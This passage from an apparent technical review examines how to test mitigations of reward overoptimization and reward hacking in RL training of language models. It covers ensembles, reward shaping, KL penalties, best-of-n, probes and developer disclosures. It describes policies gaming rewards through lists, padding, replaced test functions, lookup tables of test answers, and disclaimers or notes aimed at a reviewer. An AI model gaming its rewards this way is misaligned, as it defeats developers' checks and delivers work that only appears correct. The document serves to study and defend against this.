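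With best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under the two cautious methods, and concluded that these practically eliminate it. But they tested only up to d = 2.9, and in that range single reward models declined visibly only with noisy labels, so the runs with clean labels could hardly show that ensembles prevent a decline. The noisy runs are better evidence that the ensembles helped, but the ensembles may only have delayed the decline past d = 2.9. Under the best-of-n law, if a single model peaked at d = 2, an ensemble with half the value of b would peak at d = 4, and reaching that distance would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

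In PPO runs of 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. When a KL penalty of 0.01 was added, the gold score no longer declined and almost no quality was lost. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, and the final policy was noticeably worse. A short run can also understate how much a mitigation helps. With the largest reward model, part of the ensembles' advantage appeared only after step 3,000.

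Coste and colleagues also trained for 10,000 steps with a smaller reward model, noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty. The ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop early. This is good evidence for combining an ensemble with a penalty but weaker evidence for the ensemble alone, because the penalty may have held the policy at a roughly constant distance from its starting point, so that the extra steps would have added little optimization. Without a penalty, the same ensembles' gold scores had already declined within 3,000 steps. A 10,000-step run without the penalty would have been a stronger test.

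### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained for 20,000 steps and reached a less favourable conclusion. They used real human preferences and pretrained each reward model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five versions five times. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretraining seed with more diverse ensembles built from several.

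To move policies different distances from the start, they trained a separate policy at each strength of KL penalty. A larger reward model then scored the results. These are its scores for the dialogue task when the policies trained on the smallest reward models, with ensembles using the average score:

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble with shared pretraining | Ensemble with different pretraining |
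|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The penalty gets weaker down the table, and the policies move further. The single model's score peaks at a penalty of 0.1, and the diverse ensemble's at 0.05. If the researchers had stopped at 0.05, the diverse ensemble would have appeared to prevent the decline. At 0.025 its score falls too, though much less than the other scores.

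With the largest reward models, the diverse ensemble's score was still rising at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01. But the model that supplied these scores had learned from the same preference data as the reward models. So the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, to compare the trained policies' responses with those of the starting policy. This comparison showed more exploitation than the scores did, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting policy.

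Shared pretraining can hide exploitation in the same way. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, the gain was 1.96 points as measured by other reward models with the same pretraining, but only 1.68 as measured by those with different pretraining. All of the models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, so accuracy did not reveal the difference.

Some exploits earned high rewards from every member of the diverse ensembles. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's responses after training with the ensemble. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could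 be wrong. An ensemble can't correct such errors because all its members make them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy into regions far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

They also criticize Coste and colleagues for comparing methods by following the gold score along a single run. The policy a run reaches at a given KL divergence isn't necessarily the best one at that divergence, and longer training might find another with a higher reward. Two policies at the same divergence may therefore have been optimized to different degrees, which is a reason to compare their proxy gains as well.

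*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* tests an ensemble that needs less compute because its three small output layers share one base model. The reward is the lowest of their three scores. After 15 passes of PPO, this design's gold scores were similar to those of an ensemble of three separate models. That supports using it in place of an ordinary ensemble, but it doesn't show that the design prevents exploitation, because an ordinary ensemble may only delay it. The three reward models share almost all their weights, so they are probably more likely than separately pretrained models to make the same mistakes. The proxy and gold models also came from the same family, so the gold scores could miss some of those mistakes.

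### Reward shaping over one and two passes

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a change to the reward itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the proxy score r of a response with the score r₀ of a reference response to the same prompt, and uses

reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀))).

The reward rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1, so a policy that is well ahead of the reference gains little from pushing the proxy score higher. Increasing the policy's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 points raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, while increasing it from 4 to 6 points adds less than 0.02.

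This formula weakens the incentive to exploit the proxy without removing it. A higher proxy score always gives a higher reward, so the responses to any prompt stay in the same order, and an exploit that scored above honest work before the change still does.

The researchers trained a policy with 2 billion parameters using PPO. After one pass over the data, three mitigations had held up: PAR, WARM (which averages the weights of several reward models) and Minmax (which rescales the reward using the lowest and highest values so far). The win rates below are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length:

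| Method | After one pass | Best checkpoint within the pass |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR's final checkpoint scores above its "best" one because the researchers chose the best checkpoints on a different set of prompts, which avoids the bias from picking the highest score. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would have done as well with no mitigation as with PAR. PAR's benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the developer can stop training at almost any point.

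When Fu and colleagues trained the three surviving methods for a second pass, performance declined with WARM and Minmax but not with PAR. After only one pass, all three would have appeared to solve the problem. The researchers cautiously conclude that exploitation is unavoidable if training lasts long enough, and that PAR allows more time to stop training before it occurs.

Part of that window may come from slower optimization. In the one-pass runs, several methods began to fail when the proxy score reached about 6, but PAR and Minmax stayed below that level, so those runs can't show whether PAR would be safe at a score of 8. The researchers also saw no reward exploitation with GRPO, even without shaping. They attribute this to GRPO not having the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards. PAR may therefore help partly by making that network easier to train, which wouldn't help with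 GRPO.

### A KL penalty as a way of stopping early

Many of these experiments also use a KL penalty, which makes it harder to tell what the mitigation did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL distance, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score and left the gold score unchanged, widening the gap between them. By the tests above, such a penalty slows or halts the run without fixing the flaws in the reward.

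A simple calculation shows how much the choice of penalty matters. The proxy rises roughly in proportion to distance, so suppose it gains 4 points per unit of d. With a penalty of β per nat, training maximizes

4d − βd²,

which is highest at d = 2/β. A penalty of 0.25 stops the policy at d = 8, and a penalty of 0.125 stops it at d = 16. Under the baseline law used earlier, with its peak at d = 7.4, the policy at d = 8 keeps over 99% of the peak gain. The policy at d = 16 keeps about half. A tester who tried only the stronger penalty would see no overoptimization and might credit the reward model.

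This may explain why Coste and colleagues needed both an ensemble and a small penalty. The ensemble would move the peak further away, and the penalty would stop the policy before it reached the peak. Together they could prevent a decline in practice, though the policy would still decline if it moved far enough.

Gao and colleagues warned that their finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. A tester should therefore plot the gold score against distance from the starting policy for at least two penalty strengths. If the curves coincide, the penalty only stops the run early. If the stronger penalty gives a higher curve, it also improves the policy at a given distance.

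### Retraining the reward model between rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* examines whether updating the reward model with new preference data stops overoptimization or only delays it. The experiments used a 410-million-parameter policy and four rounds, each with 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of PPO. The researchers ran most settings with eight seeds and scored the policies every 300 steps.

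The best variant trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original version in every round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Some overoptimization remained in every variant, and most methods gained little after the third round. On this evidence, retraining delays and reduces the decline but does not prevent it.

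Some of the benefit probably came from more data, since the last reward model in the best variant was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But a variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so collecting comparisons on responses like the policy's current ones seems to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Gao and colleagues' formula for this kind of training predicts that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds b d log k to the score. The total gain still depends on how far each round goes. With a = 3 and b = 1, four rounds that each end at the peak, d = 7.4, gain 7.4 points each, or 29.6 in total, while four rounds that each continue to d = 20.1 gain nothing.

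The variant closest to the formula's assumptions, in which each round continued from the previous round's policy, did badly. Its policies overoptimized in the first round and their responses became less varied. A better reward model did not reverse this, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policies worked better on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover. In the best variant, the policy started again each round, so the distances did not accumulate and the formula does not apply.

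A test of iterated training should therefore report how far each round continued past its own peak. If every round stops early, the lack of visible exploitation may be due as much to early stopping as to the new reward models.

### A comparison that ran for twice as long

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested whether one of their results was only a delay. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on LeetCode problems with a replaceable test function, using ten seeds per setting. They counted a run as exploiting its reward mainly when exploits outnumbered correct answers.

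With no other mitigation, all ten runs on hard problems exploited the reward, compared with six of ten on an easier set of the same size. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier problems, so the four runs that had not exploited the reward might have needed more time. Extending the runs on easier problems to 800 steps barely changed exploit rates or test performance in any of them, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

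Training for 800 steps is a demanding check. In the similar LeetCode runs described earlier, exploits overtook correct answers after 80 to 100 steps, and 800 steps is more than four times that wait even with 70 steps added. If easy problems only delayed exploitation, at least one of the four clean runs would probably have started exploiting. But four runs is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, even if up to 53% of such runs began exploiting between steps 400 and 800, it would not be unlikely for all four to stay clean.

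Wong and colleagues interpret the stability as a sign that training had converged. That is plausible under GRPO, which learns little once all the rollouts for most prompts get the same reward, but it also means the last 400 steps may have moved the policy very little. The result is strong evidence about what happens if a developer keeps training on these easy problems, but weaker evidence about a policy that later moves on to harder ones, where learning could start again. Recording the distance at steps 400 and 800 would show how much further the policy had moved. Because of the cost, the researchers did not extend their other runs, so their other comparisons hold only for the original lengths.

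### A protocol for testing a mitigation

1. Train the unprotected baseline with several seeds until it clearly exploits its reward. The threshold could be an 11% fall from the peak gain, or exploits in half of rollouts. If the baseline never gets there, the comparison can't show what the mitigation does, and the tester needs a longer run or a weaker proxy.

2. Choose the shortest delay that the test has to detect, and set the run length from it. A gradual decline becomes visible at about 1.5 times the peak distance. To detect a mitigation that doubles the peak distance, the mitigated policy therefore has to go three times as far as the baseline's peak. For a sudden exploit, detecting a doubled onset takes more than twice as many steps as the slowest baseline run needed.

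3. Hold the learning rate constant after any warm-up, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. If it shrinks towards the end, the last steps cover little distance and the run is less demanding than its length suggests. The tester should also save the optimizer's internal state along with the weights, so that a clean run can continue later.

4. Train the mitigated policy with the same seeds and data order, and compare it with the baseline at equal distance and equal gain on the original proxy. If a KL penalty holds it short of the planned distance, repeat the comparison with a weaker penalty.

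5. Score both policies with a second metric that shares neither training data nor pretraining with the reward model, and read samples from the last checkpoints for habits such as lists or padding.

The tester should fix the stopping rule before training starts. A mitigated run can end when exploitation exceeds the threshold at two checkpoints in a row, or when the policy reaches the planned distance. It can also end when the distance and proxy reward have stopped changing, but the report should then give the distance at which the policy settled and not count the steps after that as extra evidence. The run should not end just because the baseline has failed, since at that point a mitigation that only delays exploitation looks most like one that prevents it.

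If the budget allows only some runs to continue, the tester should extend all the mitigated runs that are still clean, because extending runs that have already reached onset would reveal little more. With the baseline peak at d = 7.4, clean runs that reached d = 22 would support the claim that the mitigation prevented visible exploitation up to about three times the baseline peak distance, and later testers could try to exceed that limit.

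## Signs of later exploitation that can be read from short runs

A tester may not have the budget to train a clean run to three times the baseline's peak distance. In that case, evidence can come from the starting policy's responses, early checkpoints or the reward model itself. The SimHack simulator described earlier is an option if the exploit is already known and the tester has labelled runs. Other substitutes need less preparation, but most are better at revealing a flaw than at ruling one out.

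### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

A best-of-n test needs no training. One large pool of responses is enough to test every smaller n, because the same scores determine which response would be selected from any 10 or 100 of them.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula, d(a − b d), using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. Because they chose the formula before running this experiment, they could not have picked it to match the new data.

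A hypothetical case shows why the order matters. Suppose the gold score is 0.91 at d = 1.2 and 1.25 at d = 2.4, which is close to n = 1,000. The best-of-n formula that passes through both points predicts a fall to 1.16 at d = 3.2, or n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b log d), can pass through the same two points but predicts a rise to 1.35. Only the later measurement can show which prediction is right. Still, the distance grew by only 30% in the real experiment, so its success is weak evidence for predictions at much greater distances. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose faster than their extrapolations predicted.

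Best-of-n can stand in for reinforcement learning because, as described earlier, the two gave fairly similar gold scores at a given proxy gain. This is probably because true quality at a given proxy score depends mainly on the reward model's errors among the responses a method can reach. If both methods reach similar responses, a tester can use best-of-n's gold score at a given proxy gain to roughly forecast a trained policy's gold score at the same gain.

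The forecast fails for exploits that training has to build up in stages. Suppose an exploit combines two unusual behaviors, each of which appears independently in one response in 1,000. Only one response in a million contains both, so a best-of-60,000 sample has a 6% chance of including the exploit. If one of the behaviors earns some reward by itself, training can make it common. The full exploit then appears in about one rollout in 1,000, or once every four steps at 256 rollouts per step.

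*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this dependence on reach with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. With a proxy that overrates initially rare outputs, unrestricted optimization of the policy's probabilities raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. A more limited method, which represents prompting, ends at 0.60, so a tester who relied on it would report a large improvement. With a proxy that overrates an already common output, both unrestricted optimization and best-of-n make the policy worse from the start. Even the limited method exploits that error and selects a policy with a true reward of only 0.04.

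### Which responses best-of-n tests

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate how much each part of the score range matters. Rank the responses to a prompt by proxy score, with u = 0 for the lowest and u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The average quality of best-of-n is then

∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top ranks as n grows. If a reward model is wrong only about the responses it ranks in the top 0.1%, the winner comes from that group 3% of the time in best-of-32 and 63% of the time in best-of-1,000. Quality can decline with n only if Q turns down somewhere, and a pool of n responses provides almost no information about a downturn confined to a top fraction much smaller than 1/n.

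Gui and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a pool can be too small to reveal the eventual decline in quality. They added random errors to the true quality and tested pools up to n = 512. Quality rose and then fell when very large errors were fairly common, but it was still rising at 512 when they were rarer, even though the theory guarantees that it eventually returns to its starting level.

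They also tested real reward models, using data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced a benchmark to predict how well policies would turn out, because full training for every reward model costs too much. The data contain 32 responses per prompt and cover 13 reward models on five tasks, which gives 65 combinations. In six of these, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and then fell 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, quality fell from the first additional response, by 8 to 17 points in total.

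Gui and colleagues then checked whether the quality of the top eighth could predict when a limit on n would help. For each combination, they measured this quality and chose the limit on half of the prompts, tested the limit on the other half, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in 9 of the 130 tests. The predictor's AUROC was 0.983, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. The spread of the proxy scores, which can be measured without a gold metric, reached only 0.355. With just nine positive cases, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The tests also all involved selecting among 32 responses rather than training.

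### Scoring reward models by overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce a best-of-n experiment to one number per reward model. They fit the best-of-n law to the proxy and gold scores and calculate

γ = (area between the two curves)/(area under the gold curve).

A lower γ means that the proxy follows true quality more closely. Across 14 reward models tested on mathematics problems, with correct answers as the gold metric, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well policies performed after PPO training. It was also closely related to best-of-64 results, but that is less surprising because γ comes from best-of-n. Accuracy on preference pairs is a weaker guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a separate study with a similar title, found that reward models with similar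 accuracy can produce quite different policies.

A tester cannot tell from a high γ how soon quality will decline, or whether it will decline at all. Suppose the proxy gains one point per unit of d. If the gold score always gains 0.52 points per unit, γ is 0.92 and quality never falls. If the gold score instead follows d(1 − 0.3d), γ over the range up to d = 2.4 is also 0.92, but quality peaks at d = 1.7 and has lost 19% of its peak gain by d = 2.4. The tester should therefore also look at the gold curve.

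The measurement also requires every reward model to score 512,000 responses, 1,024 for each of 500 problems. Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs that need less computation and checked how well each predicted γ. A design that compared one human-written solution with one wrong answer from GPT-4 explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one of their policies. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could separate the two by style. A design that compared three correct and three incorrect answers from a range of models explained 94%, and would need only 3,000 scores for 500 problems.

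The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation after PPO, where another design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm and its settings, and recommend using γ to check a benchmark instead of tuning the benchmark to match γ.

### A stopping rule from geometry

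Another approach is to stop training before quality can fall, without measuring quality at each checkpoint. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule of this kind for small simulated worlds. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which the score under that reward rises steadily.

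Suppose a policy chooses among answers A, B and C. The proxy gives them 3, 2 and 0 points, but their true values are 2, 3 and 0. Training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Edge | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Giving up C raises both scores. Once C is gone, the policy has reached an edge of the shape, and the only way left to raise the proxy is to replace B with A, which lowers the true score. The true score can therefore start to fall without any change in the reward or the policy's abilities, once there are no improvements left that both rewards favour.

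At the edge, the proxy also starts to rise more slowly for the distance moved. The rule uses this slowdown and stops training when

(proxy gained)/(distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain),

where θ is the largest angle that the tester thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Distance here is the straight-line distance between the two policies' action frequencies, not d. In the example, the steepest gain is 2.16 per unit and the true angle is 38°, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true score is highest.

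The tester can apply the rule without gold scores during training, but needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the tester had assumed an angle of at most 15°, the threshold would have been 0.56 and training would have continued to the end. Experts could estimate the angle by scoring a sample of responses, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions about the reward, close agreement on what the starting policy does places no limit on losses in situations it never visits. A sample without the exploit can therefore make the angle look too small.

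Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, random networks and trees of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall. In the example, if the proxy had been right, stopping at the edge would have left the score at 2.6 instead of 3.

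Nobody can calculate these action frequencies exactly for a language model, because every possible stretch of text is a separate situation. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that replacing the distance with d would not work. Their proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, even where gold scores were falling, so a tester waiting for the proxy to slow down could have missed the decline.

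### Questions put to early checkpoints

Beigi and colleagues found a warning sign in real reinforcement learning runs. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the checkpoint whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what made that possible. Two other language models graded the answers. The probe score was the share of programs for which the checkpoint did well on all three questions.

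The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before exploits consistently appeared in a quarter of rollouts. It also helped predict later exploitation among checkpoints with exploits in fewer than 5% of rollouts. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate was 5% for those with low probe scores and 37% for those with high ones. Reading the model's internal activity gave only a few more steps of warning than asking it questions.

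This is good evidence that the questions add information beyond a count of current exploits, but the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so its hit rate on other runs is unknown. The gold score had also peaked near step 100, so a tester with the complete tests would already have had reason to look closer. When training switched to the gold reward, exploits fell to 3% of rollouts while the probe score stayed near 0.73. The high score was a false alarm for that run, but it did reflect what the policy could do, since exploitation returned quickly once the flawed reward was restored.

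### Starting the model partway into an exploit

Rare exploits are expensive to find by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to look for them by writing the opening of the model's reasoning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits, without any reasoning.
2. Let the copy solve the same problems with reasoning, and keep the reasoning that leads to exploits.
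3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the checkpoint under test, and let it continue.
4. Count the exploits, weighting each by how likely the checkpoint was to write that opening itself.

If the copy writes an opening once in 1,000 attempts and the checkpoint would write it once in 10 million, each resulting exploit counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit. This technique, called importance sampling, would give the correct rate on average if the openings covered all the routes to an exploit.

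The early estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 exploits per billion responses, while direct sampling found about 3 per 10,000. At a slightly later checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those 35, the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that exploited the tests, so openings about cheating missed the most common kind of exploit.

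The trend was more useful than the estimates themselves. EleutherAI used it to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of responses. Of the 16 cases, 6 did. The trend had an AUROC of 0.90 at the first cutoff, equivalent to ranking 54 of the 60 pairs of positive and negative cases correctly, and 1.00 after slightly more training. Predictions based on openings written by a different model, Claude, were no better than chance.

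A perfect score means some threshold would have caught every case without a false alarm, but a tester would have to know that threshold in advance. The task was also easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from a model trained on ordinary data. In the model trained to exploit, only two of the eight exploit types stayed below 10%, and a random ranking would put both at the bottom one time in 28. All the models learned from example solutions, so the method still needs a test in reinforcement learning, where exploits are not supplied in advance.

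### Length, entropy and disagreement

Response length, entropy and disagreement among reward models are much easier to record. Each can change for harmless reasons, and each can fail to reveal exploitation. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries doubled in length under one reward and became shorter under another, so a decrease in length can also be a warning sign. Entropy falls when a policy settles on a successful strategy, whether or not that strategy exploits the reward.

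Disagreement among the reward models is a more direct sign that the policy has moved beyond what they learned. But they may not disagree about an exploit they all overrate, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task.

The policy's internal activity may also help predict exploitation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found clear differences in this activity between eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones. The responses had already been labelled, so the comparison doesn't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for prediction. A sudden change in any of these signals is a good reason to score more checkpoints with the gold metric, but a steady signal doesn't justify scoring fewer.

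### Repeated optimization without training

A tester can also let a capable agent try to raise its reward over many rounds without changing its weights. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with coding agents on 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests check each feature separately, and hidden tests check combinations of the same features. In each round, an agent revises a program, and a search procedure uses the visible test score to choose which version to develop next.

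The typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero as the search ran for more rounds, and for two of the three agents it increased late in the search. The largest gaps often grew as well. In one search, the agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

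Best-of-n would be very unlikely to find such a program in a single response. Repeated rounds can build up an exploit because each round starts from earlier work, so this is the cheap method most similar to training. The runs cost an average of about $19 each in model fees.

However, gaps between visible and hidden test scores came more often from features that worked separately but failed together than from deliberate exploitation. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The tester therefore has to read some of the programs to identify the cause. Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results, cutting the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raising it by 25 points on the compiler task.

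Changing the tasks tests for overfitting rather than reward exploitation. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tuned the software around an agent on one set of tasks and then added new ones. One tuning method, GEPA, made strong gains on the original tasks that transferred weakly or negatively to the new ones, which is evidence of overfitting. An exploit that works on every task would transfer well, so a tester also needs hidden tests that score the work differently.

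### Ranking the substitutes

The ranking below puts first the methods whose positive results give the most direct evidence of an exploitable reward:

| Substitute | What it can rule in | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts by a capable agent | A specific exploit that the reward favours | Exploits that the agent did not find |
| Best-of-n with a gold metric | A decline in quality among responses the policy already gives | Exploits much rarer than one in n, or built up by training |
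| Questions to early checkpoints | A policy that understands known exploits | Exploits missing from the questions |
| Overoptimization score (γ) | A reward model that follows quality worse than others | A decline beyond the tested distance |
| Trends from planted reasoning | A known exploit that may be becoming more likely | Accidental or unknown exploits |
| Length, entropy and disagreement | A change worth investigating | Almost any exploit |

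The stopping rule is the only method here that could rule out a decline, but its guarantee depends on a limit on θ that a tester can rarely justify for a language model.

Even an accurate indicator gives many false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose 70 of 1,000 training recipes would eventually exploit their reward, and an indicator catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It would flag 63 recipes correctly and 93 wrongly, so about 40% of its alarms would be right. Such an alarm justifies a longer run, but the reward is worth fixing immediately if an agent has already found an exploit.

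Clean results from several methods are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the methods can miss the same exploits. Best-of-n and γ depend on what the starting policy already produces, and the questions and planted reasoning depend on exploits that someone has already described. A tester with a small budget should begin with an agent search and a best-of-n test. If neither finds a problem, the remaining money is better spent on one longer training run than on more probes of the same kind, because only training tests what the policy can learn from its own rewards.

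## Carrying a test result over to a full-size training run

If a short run or a substitute that uses less compute shows no reward exploitation, that result holds only for the amount of optimization the test applied. Developers' own training runs often apply far more. A tester therefore has to compare the test with the planned run and keep testing once that run begins.

### How long production runs are

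Step counts alone are a poor way to compare training runs, because the amount of training in each step varies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards before making R1, took 10,400 steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a training timeline of only 30 steps for a Xiaomi model with about a trillion parameters. But each of those steps used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the rollouts averaged over 100,000 tokens. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million.

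Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. The table compares these runs with the average of the 325 coding runs by Deng and colleagues:

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts | Chance of never sampling a one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
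| Deng and colleagues (average) | 230 | 260 | 59,000 | 94% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 25,088 | 750,000 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 0.5% |
| Khatri and colleagues (8 billion parameters) | 7,400 | 768 | 5.7 million | 0.3% |

The last column uses the waiting-time model described earlier, and the bottom row assumes the batch size that Khatri and colleagues normally used. An exploit this rare would almost never appear in the academic run and would almost certainly appear in the two longest ones. The estimate for Xiaomi's run is probably too low, because a long rollout with many tool calls gives the policy more chances to find an exploit than a single short program.

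The difference matters just as much when the decline is gradual. Suppose the gold score peaks at step 1,000 in training without a KL penalty. Under the reinforcement learning law, a 400-step test would end with the score still rising, at 77% of its peak gain. A 10,400-step run with the same recipe would lose the entire gain long before the end.

A test for rare exploits should therefore match the planned run's total rollouts, and a test for gradual decline should match the planned run's distance d. Developers' logs may not contain that distance. For example, DeepSeek replaced the comparison policy every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, so the KL penalty measured only how far the model had moved since the last replacement.

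Full-size training runs can also grow from one model generation to the next, so a test that was long enough for one generation may be far too short for the next. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

### Why DeepSeek used preference rewards late and briefly

DeepSeek limited its exposure to a flawed reward by training on it for fewer steps. It avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because they are open to exploitation in large-scale training and take a lot of compute to retrain, but R1 needed them for helpfulness and safety. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. The curve mentioned earlier supports this, as it shows the helpfulness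 reward rising while results on Codeforces fell.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths to try to prevent a common flaw, in which the model simply learns to favour long answers, but exploitation still appeared.

If the batch size stayed at 512, the last 400 steps used about 205,000 rollouts, or 4% of the number in R1-Zero's run. A good final model is evidence that this reward was usable for those 400 steps. A developer who applied the same reward for all 1,700 steps would need a new test.

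### Exploitation that developers noticed late

Developers have disclosed several cases of finding exploitation well after it began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to exploit rewards until late in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments (the tasks, their tools and their scoring rules).

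By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, with exploits and configuration errors "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for exploits, broken tasks or configuration errors. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

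OpenAI took months to explain a much more harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it checked ChatGPT's verbal habits after the release of GPT-5.1 and found that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before. It did not consider the increase alarming. The habit grew again after GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

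OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward favoured the outputs that contained those words. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and published its explanation on April 29. The cause therefore went unidentified for roughly four to six months after the first clear sighting, and the reward had been in effect for longer than that.

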